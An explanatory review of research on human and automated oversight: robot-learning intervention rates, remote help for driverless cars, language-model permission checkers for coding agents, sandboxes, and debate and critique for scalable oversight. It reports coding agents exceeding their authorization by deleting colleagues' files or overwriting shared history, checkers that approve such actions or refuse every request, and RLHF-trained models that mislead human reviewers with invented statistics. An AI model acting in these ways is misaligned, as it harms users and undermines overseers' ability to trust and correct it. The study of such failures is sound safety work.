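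The program then has to get the robot moving again. Its memory contains situations from earlier takeovers, each paired with a good position that the robot reached later in the same attempt. The program finds the most similar situation and steers the robot towards the paired position, using a policy trained by imitation. On two tasks, removing this memory left stall detection unchanged, but success fell from 95% to 85% and people had to step in more often.

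Deng and colleagues added the program to HIL-SERL and compared it with HIL-SERL alone on a physical robot arm.

| Task | Human-controlled steps, HIL-SERL | Human-controlled steps, with UniIntervene | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an eggplant | 28.7% | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
| Insert a tube | 30.2% | 15.8% | 60% | 70% |
| Insert a memory module | 32.3% | 12.1% | 85% | 95% |
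| Wipe a whiteboard | 30.5% | 10.9% | 85% | 90% |
| Fold a towel | 49.8% | 24.1% | 85% | 90% |
| Average | 34.3% | 14.6% | 81% | 88% |

Human control fell by half or more on nearly every task. There were seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be chance, although success rose on all five tasks. A rival method that intervened when it predicted failure reduced human control to 24.6%, but its success rate was only 77%. It did worst when failures were hard to see, such as a memory module not quite in its slot.

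### From 14.6% to 0.77%?

UniIntervene's stall detector and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) replaced them with a scheduler that learns during training which of three controllers should act. The first is the policy being trained, the second steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and the third is a program that locates the objects and carries out a planned sequence of moves and grips.

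The scheduler's reward includes a small penalty for using either of the two helpers. The scheduler could still rely on them too much, so the system regularly runs the policy without help for a while. These periods get longer if the policy repeatedly makes enough progress.

People controlled only 0.77% of training steps, and the finished policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials. In the same experiments, people controlled 54.03% of steps with HIL-SERL and 18.84% with the original UniIntervene, and the policies from both methods succeeded in 83.67% of trials.

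The fall from 14.6% in June to 0.77% in October is not a fair measure of the improvement. Both papers count human-controlled steps, but two of the five tasks changed, and HIL-SERL's rate also rose from 34.3% to 54.03%. On wiping a whiteboard, which both papers tested, HIL-SERL's rate rose from 30.5% to 63.11%. UniIntervene's rates for the whiteboard and tube tasks are identical in both papers (10.9% and 15.8%), so Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier measurements. If so, even the comparison within the October paper mixes old and new measurements and is not entirely fair.

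The 0.77% also excludes automated help. The rate is 56.04% if we count every step on which a person or an automated helper replaced the policy. The policies did become more independent during training. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%. But when the researchers removed the program with the planned moves, final success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the help that people used to give during training now comes from a program that must be prepared beforehand.

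The intervention rate also excludes time spent watching the robot. Training on the ring task took about 131 minutes, and people controlled the robot for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But someone still had to be ready to stop an unsafe movement. If that person watched throughout, supervision took about 131 minutes.

### Asking when help will be useful

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a network on 134 simulated missions so that an exploring robot would ask for help when it was likely to make a difference. The network decided when to ask, and predicted how well the robot would progress alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The robot mostly asked when it was unlikely to get far alone, particularly if help looked useful.

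Twenty people then supervised a physical four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. In one session the robot sent no requests for help. In another it used a simple alarm that went off if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No requests | Simple alarm | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
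| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests reduced interruptions and workload while the robot covered more ground. People did not trust the robot significantly more or less than with the simple alarm.

However, the training reward measured exploration and penalised any request where a person helped but the robot covered no new ground. If an operator's only useful advice was to stay away from a ledge, the robot would learn that it should not have asked.

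Studies of robots measure human effort in such different ways that their figures are hard to compare.

| Study | Measure of human effort | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | Takeovers and human-controlled steps per successful episode | Failed episodes |
| Deng and colleagues | Share of training steps under human control | Time spent watching |
| Lin and colleagues | Share of training steps under human control | Time spent watching; automated help, which they report separately |
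| Jiang and colleagues | Requests per ten-minute session | Interventions that the robot did not request |

### How people really take over

Tests with people are slow, so researchers often develop their methods with simulated supervisors. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated supervisors with human ones. Eight people each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they controlled it for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

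The human supervisors tended to take over after a period in which the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not they took over, whereas a common kind of simulated supervisor steps in when the robot chooses a poor action. The instructions may partly explain this difference, since the study was set up for people to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

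The participants' corrections were often poor. After a correction, the remaining route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. All these measurements use a trained policy as the standard, which may undervalue a different but sensible approach, such as grasping an object from the other side.

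These differences affect which learning methods look best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with four real supervisors, then repeated the ranking with simulated ones. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress gave the same order as the people. One that reacted to poor individual actions favoured HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections. Copying worked well in a further test with flawless simulated corrections, which real people don't provide.

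Even the best simulated supervisor predicted individual takeovers poorly. Only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted were real, and it missed 39% of the real ones. It may still be good enough to rank methods.

Q-OIL, the learning method in the paper, treats corrections as hints about what to try. Each step under human control earns a bonus b in addition to the task reward r, but this bonus must not reward the mistake that made the person step in. Reinforcement learning often uses a critic, a network that estimates the total reward to expect after an action, partly from its own estimate for the next state. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ, the weight on the next state's estimate, is 0.9. With an ordinary critic, the bonus would add 0.45 to the value of the mistake just before the takeover and about 0.41 to the value of the action before that, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued.

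Q-OIL therefore trains two critics towards different targets:

task critic: r + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next state)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next state).

The policy learns from the optimistic critic. Because both critics use the task critic to estimate future rewards, the bonus applies only to the human-controlled steps and does not spread to the mistakes before them. The policy also learns to imitate the corrections, but only weakly. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less, and the robot can drop a correction if it finds a better action.

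A physical two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials. With the strongest rival method, it never succeeded. People controlled 18.1% of training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the rival. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the robot succeeded in 70% of trials with Q-OIL and 30% with the rival, though each method had only ten trials.

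### Less help does not mean less danger

Deng and colleagues conclude that the main burden of training robots with human help is slow progress rather than catastrophic failure. If so, a method can save most of the human effort without teaching the robot anything about danger. Imagine a training run of 10,000 steps in which people control the robot for 3,400 steps because it is stuck and for 30 to prevent collisions. If a program takes over 1,970 of the steps on which the robot is stuck, the rate of human control falls from 34.3% to 14.6%, but people still have to prevent every collision. If the robot also learned to avoid all collisions, the rate would be 14.3%. That difference is too small to show whether the robot has learned to avoid them.

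People still handle most of the dangerous situations in these systems. Deng and colleagues say human supervision is still important for rare or unsafe failures that their recovery policy cannot resolve. With UniIntervene++, people took over mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The remaining 0.77% may therefore include much of the supervision that matters most for safety.

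Q-OIL also gives no penalty to the action that caused a takeover. If a person steers the robot away from a ledge, the robot learns that the person's movement was promising. Unless the task reward reflects the danger, it does not learn that its own previous movement was dangerous. The Atari blocker learned directly from the actions that people stopped.

A falling intervention rate could also mean that the supervisor has stopped paying attention. To find out whether a robot has learned about a danger, researchers would have to record why people took over and test the robot near that danger.

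### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already rely on requests for help on a large scale. The robotaxi company Waymo reports, in a letter of 17 February 2026 published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars.

Waymo's cars send requests to human agents when a situation is ambiguous, and each car's own software stays in control while it waits. The agents may check whether a car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle, but they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A more experienced team responds to collisions and talks to the police. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car can reject the advice.

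Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week at the time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock could spend an average of at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on each trip, including time waiting for requests. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo said in its letter only that requests per mile have fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Practice also differs between companies. Tesla, for example, allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

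The staffing figures also do not measure how good the advice is. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in January 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash. The car had sent the right query and was able to reject bad advice, but this did not prevent the mistake. As in the theorems on asking for help, its safety depended on the person who answered.

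## Can a language model approve an agent's actions in a person's place?

Waymo pays people to answer its cars' questions, but makers of coding agents increasingly send their agents' questions to a second language model, called a permission checker. Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Qwen Code all have one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's checker is now on by default on every paid plan.

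A person who approves an agent's actions by hand can consider both whether an action could do damage and whether it is what they wanted. A language model doing the checking can judge damage from general knowledge, but it has to infer what the person wanted from whatever they wrote.

### A quick check and a slow one

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which fixed rules let harmless actions through without any check. These include reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the checker.

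The checker first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If this quick check flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons step by step before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to the person.

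Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, ordinary actions | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check can only release actions that the quick check has flagged, so it reduces false blocks and adds misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions overreach. The quick check alone would stop about 850 good actions and miss 0.7 bad ones on average. Adding the slow check would reduce the good actions stopped to about 40 and raise the misses to 1.7. Accepting one more miss for about 800 fewer interruptions is worthwhile only if the agent can undo the damage. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate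 could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The checker's instructions already define anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried other wordings and found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It has since put the gravest actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, in a category that the checker is designed never to approve, even if the user requests them.

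The March checker read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, partly because an agent can argue persuasively for its own actions. Adding this material made the checker worse at spotting overreach. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool output, though, the checker can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that ID or made it up.

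OpenAI's checker has less to do because Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose limits the computer enforces. The checker reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI illustrates the reduction in requests to a person with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The checker approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent found another way to do four of those. This left a person with three requests instead of 720. The checker refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

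### Most actions outside the user's scope get through

These miss rates, like the 11% from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, come mostly from actions that look dangerous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied actions that look ordinary. In November 2026 they ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, which involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). For each task, the benchmark lists the objects the agent may change, called the authorization scope. An action that targets any other object is out of scope.

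In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files. The benchmark allows only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request doesn't include this rule, and the checker approves the deletion.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
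| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged its own agent's proposals, so these figures can't be used to rank the products, and comparing rates within each product is more informative. Codex's checker blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorized ones. Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%, and Claude Code's blocked 46% and 37%. None of these differences is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart on these tasks. Out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of the 128 tasks with Claude Code, 54 with Codex and 24 with Qwen Code.

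Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer every request for a slow check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224. (Repeated runs of the ordinary Claude Code checker on the same 24 actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses, so small differences mean little.)

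They also had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, in ten set-ups. The share of out-of-scope actions missed ranged from 29% to 87%. The set-up that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones missed 29% and blocked 30% of the authorized ones. Showing the models the agent's tool outputs and each object's owner and status didn't reduce misses overall, but it cut false blocks from 25% to 16%.

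### Rules that nobody had stated

Stronger models could not solve the problem because the necessary information was missing. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool outputs. For example, a tool output might show that a file belongs to a colleague, but not that colleagues' files are off limits.

This makes the 54% to 93% range harder to interpret. The benchmark's requests leave the scope open on purpose, and its list of permitted objects is only one reasonable reading of each request. Some people who ask for old files to be removed do mean everyone's files. A human reviewer who didn't know the user's intentions might have approved the same actions, but could also have stopped to ask. Anthropic describes a similar case that its checker should block, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the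 closest name. The unstated rules explain why the checkers approved these actions, but approving a deletion based on a guess about what the user meant is still poor practice.

Vague requests also made the agents overreach more often. When the request named the objects, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions for at most 3% of requests. When it gave a range of tickets without the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code did so for 31% of requests and Codex for 75%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found the same tendency on tasks based on documented incidents and software flaws. Agents with incomplete instructions mostly guessed and went ahead instead of failing, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

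In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. Consulting the user may have prevented some violations, or the agents may have asked mainly on tasks where the limits of their authorization were easier to notice.

A checker can catch nearly nine in ten plainly dangerous commands and still miss most out-of-scope actions. A model can recognise from the command alone that wiping a live database is dangerous, whoever asks for it. Deleting one old file is routine if the file is the user's and a serious mistake if it isn't, but the command looks the same in both cases. An overall miss rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the bad actions were out of scope. If a checker misses 11% of plainly dangerous actions and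 80% of out-of-scope ones, its overall miss rate is 18% when a tenth of the bad actions are out of scope and 46% when half are.

### What happens when someone states the scope

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and software component the agent was allowed to act on. For branches, they named the protected branches instead of a component. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

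| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change of threshold could not have achieved. However, the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. The range for Codex comes from two runs.

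Some of the remaining misses occurred because the checkers could not see tool outputs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In the common procedure, models given the rules but not the outputs still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% for models given both. Tool outputs had helped little in catching misses before anyone stated the rules, but they helped a lot afterwards. Anthropic's decision to hide them from its checker therefore makes it less able to catch this kind of action.

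Codex's remaining misses had another cause. Its checker rates both how well the user's request authorizes an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. The checker had correctly rated the actions as poorly authorized, but approved them because they seemed fairly harmless. OpenAI could fix this by blocking every action with a low authorization rating, though this would also stop some helpful actions that users forgot to mention.

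Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. It rose only from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished after the software denied its attempts to write to memory files.

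These are best-case results. Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the benchmark's own answers, so it was always correct and complete. They did not test partial or mistaken rules, or measure how much work it would take users to supply good ones.

### The same action with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can apply permissions when they have all the evidence. It contains 50 scenarios, each with one action and four sets of circumstances, two that permit the action and two that forbid it. For instance, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A checker that always approves or always blocks therefore gets half of the answers wrong.

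They tested general language models and specialised guardrail models, but not the checkers in the three coding products. On the 160 test cases, two of the eight set-ups made no mistakes. One of these used Qwen3.5-27B, a general model given the policy in its instructions. Qwen3Guard let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, and a forbidden refund reads just like a permitted one.

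Jing and colleagues also took 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where the software determines the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.1% correctly and wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. So a good model can follow written permissions very reliably, at least when the policy is formal and complete.

A block doesn't always mean the checker understood the rule. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model for a detailed written review, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, and the software blocked all of those actions. In an earlier run of the same set-up, no forbidden actions went through, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. When the model had to answer in a fixed format, 71 of the permitted actions went through, and still no forbidden ones.

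Adding a second checker can also do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues required approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and a guardrail model called Safeguard. This prevented the single wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone would have approved, out of 767. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong approval could have done.

Agents also struggle to apply permissions in their own work. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 pairs of situations, with the same request permitted in one and forbidden in the other. With no information about permissions, the agents handled both situations correctly in 5.8% of pairs. With a list of what the user may do and a label showing where each piece of text came from, they did so in 49% of pairs, but still failed 37% of the authorized requests. Siu and colleagues conclude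 that permission checks belong in the software around the model.

### Who writes the rules, and how well?

If checkers need explicit rules, somebody has to write them, and short rules don't work well. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 24 models on artificial coding actions, using rules such as "permanently deletes data". When each rule was one sentence long, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of violations but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding lists of examples and counterexamples raised the detection rate of one of these models, Jev 1.14, from 89.3% to 98.2% and reduced the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%.

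The interruptions were so frequent because the software checked every action against 23 rules. Jev's false-alarm rate with the short rules was only 2.5% per rule. If the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.025)²³ ≈ 44%.

The measured rate was lower, probably because the same action often set off several false alarms. Each new rule therefore adds false alarms even if it is fairly accurate. Beno develops a commercial product of this kind. Language models wrote the test cases and the examples, so real actions may be harder to judge.

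Ordinary users may not want to write rules that decide actions in advance. In Yan's experiment, the people who set standing rules mostly chose "ask me", and they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the group with standing rules, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants personally approved the other 133 after their "ask me" rules prompted them to decide. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions.

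Selection may explain part of the difference. People who strongly objected to something could choose "never", so those who still saw requests about it were more lenient. But the group as a whole also blocked less, which selection can't explain. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but didn't clearly save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. The size of the difference is uncertain because the group had only 35 people, some of whom Yan recruited later to fill it. The tasks were everyday errands, and programmers may behave differently.

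Programmers often write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Auto mode ignores these rules because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the checker.

### Limits that don't depend on judgement

Simon Willison doubts that a language model should be the main safeguard. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects that such a checker can give different answers to the same question, and prefers a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however badly a model misreads the user's request. After Anthropic published its results with the testers, Willison still wanted agents to run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

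Anthropic replies that sandboxes are safe but need a lot of upkeep, because users must configure each new capability, and that any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues add that strict limits can make people less safe, because frustrated users turn off all protection or write overly broad exceptions. They acknowledge that their own checker "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", so it can take the circumstances of each action into account, but its answers aren't guaranteed.

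People also have to maintain the checker. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checker by default trusts only the working folder and the online copies linked to the current project. It blocks uploads to a company's other repositories or storage until someone lists them as trusted.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful work fixed limits prevent. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, once without restrictions and once under a strict policy with a short list of permitted websites, no administrator rights and write access to only a few folders. The policy lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

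Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy. They can account for at most about eight points of the loss, so agents also failed tasks they could have completed within the limits. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them only when commands failed. Many then ran out of time or delivered a wrong solution. An agent that knew its limits from the start might lose less.

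The drawbacks of limiting an agent's permissions also depend on how well the limits fit the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared ways of removing permissions that an office agent doesn't need. Limits based on the user's role removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how risky each permission was. Adding a model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%. Fixed bans on certain combinations of permissions blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments.

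Ordinary access controls can sometimes distinguish a colleague's files from the user's, which a sandbox around the whole project can't do. If a computing cluster lets people cancel only their own jobs, an agent with the user's login can't cancel anyone else's, and the checker doesn't have to infer that rule. Such limits could enforce the ownership rules that the checkers in the three-product study kept missing. They don't help when the user has the right to delete something but didn't want it deleted.

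### Combining a sandbox with a checker

In practice, the two approaches work together. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a mandatory sandbox, a managed list of permitted websites and a checker for requests that go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the checker to approve them.

A sandbox can also give the checker better evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the command `make clean`, which normally deletes files that the computer can easily rebuild. But a file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes a temporary folder and in another the source code, so a checker that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

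Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool destroyed something it shouldn't have, each paired with a safe version that used the same command. In Claude Code, replacing the built-in checker with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On 682 more varied tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and to 6.7% when Caper ran in the researchers' own software. In that software, the report also reduced false blocks by the same model from 61.8% of the safe versions to 1.0%. When the model had to predict the effects instead of seeing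 them, it prevented harm just as well but still blocked 61.8% of the safe versions.

Running each command in the sandbox first added about half a second when the model approved the command and 1.5 seconds when it didn't. Caper covers only shell commands and can't undo a message or payment that has left the sandbox. The model also needs information about what the user wanted, because deleting the same files can be the purpose of one task and a disaster in another. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

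## What if people cannot judge the work themselves?

A user who can see which files a command will delete can usually tell whether deleting them is a mistake. Other work is much harder to judge. Suppose an AI model writes a program to control the delivery robots in an office building, and the building manager has to approve it. When two robots reach the lift together, one of the program's 300 movement rules makes the second robot back up two metres. On the third floor, an open staircase is only a metre and a half behind that robot, so it would fall. The manager could read all the code without noticing this danger.

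Blockers, machine labels and well-timed questions help when people are short of time, because they make a limited supply of human judgements go further. The manager instead lacks the ability to judge the work, and a hundred managers who understood it no better would make the same mistake. Scalable oversight has to deal with both problems, and a method that eases one can make the other worse.

### Answers that convince without being right

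In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what can happen when developers train a model on approval from people who can't judge its work well. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reward models fitted to human judgements scored the answers. To imitate a hurried reviewer, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

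Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training | All work misjudged, before | All work misjudged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
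| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that were hard to read, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

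More labels of the same kind would not have helped, however cheap they were. Suppose each evaluator independently has the same chance of approving a wrong answer, given in the first row. Before training, a majority vote of eleven evaluators would cut the share of wrong answers approved from 41% to 27%. After training, the same vote would raise it from 65% to 85%. When most evaluators would approve a wrong answer, adding labels makes the mistake look more certain.

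The experiment does not fully separate a lack of ability from a lack of time. People without a time limit had worked out the right answers, so the evaluators would probably have done better with an hour each. For work that people can't judge even with plenty of time, someone has to make the judgement easier.

### A critic that points to the fault

The simplest aid is a second model that reads the program and writes a critique. The critique might flag rule 212 for moving a robot backwards without checking the floor plan. The manager can then look up the rule, measure the distance to the stairs and reject the program. This assumes that a fault is much easier to confirm than to find, and that the manager checks the criticism instead of just believing it.

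*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the models also invent flaws. Larger models write better critiques, and their answers are also harder to criticise.

People seem to benefit more from help they can check than from a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating the accuracy of factual statements were right 73.3% of the time when an assistant gave them search results and selected evidence. This was significantly better than working alone or reading a debate. Versions that added the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence gave no significant improvement over working alone, possibly because they helped when the assistant was right and misled people when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*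 (2026) reports that reviewers of 204 court cases were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant and needed about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

If the critique is too hard to judge, another model can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this may suit people because they then compare two arguments, which is often easier than judging work from scratch.

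In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic could improve the labels used to train a stronger model. A weaker model judged whether the stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were right. In one condition, called consultancy, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its answer. In the other, which the researchers call debate, a critic also read the answer and was free to agree or disagree with it.

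The critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no significant difference in the other two pairings. In the successful pairings, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. Approving wrong answers is the error that matters most for safety, because it rewards the model for giving them.

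Unlike the others, the successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and a judge that verified what the critic wrote. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds changed hardly any verdicts. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so they could not see whether it would learn to exploit the judge.

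### Two models that argue

In a full debate, one model argues that the program is safe, another argues that it is dangerous, and the manager chooses the winner. The first might write that robots always check behind them before reversing, and the second might reply that rule 212 skips the check. The manager then only has to look at that rule instead of understanding the whole program. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The debaters must also really oppose each other, because two cooperating models could deceive the manager.

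In theory, the judge has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a question that a computer could answer in s simple steps, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step it is, then its result and two inputs, which takes at most

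log₂ s + 3

bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the error and that the question breaks down into steps with definite answers. Checking one rule against a floor plan comes close to this, but deciding whether a building is pleasant to work in does not.

People fall well short of this ideal judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, including controlled nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. People without expertise chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The table also shows results for AI judges that took the same test without any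 instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
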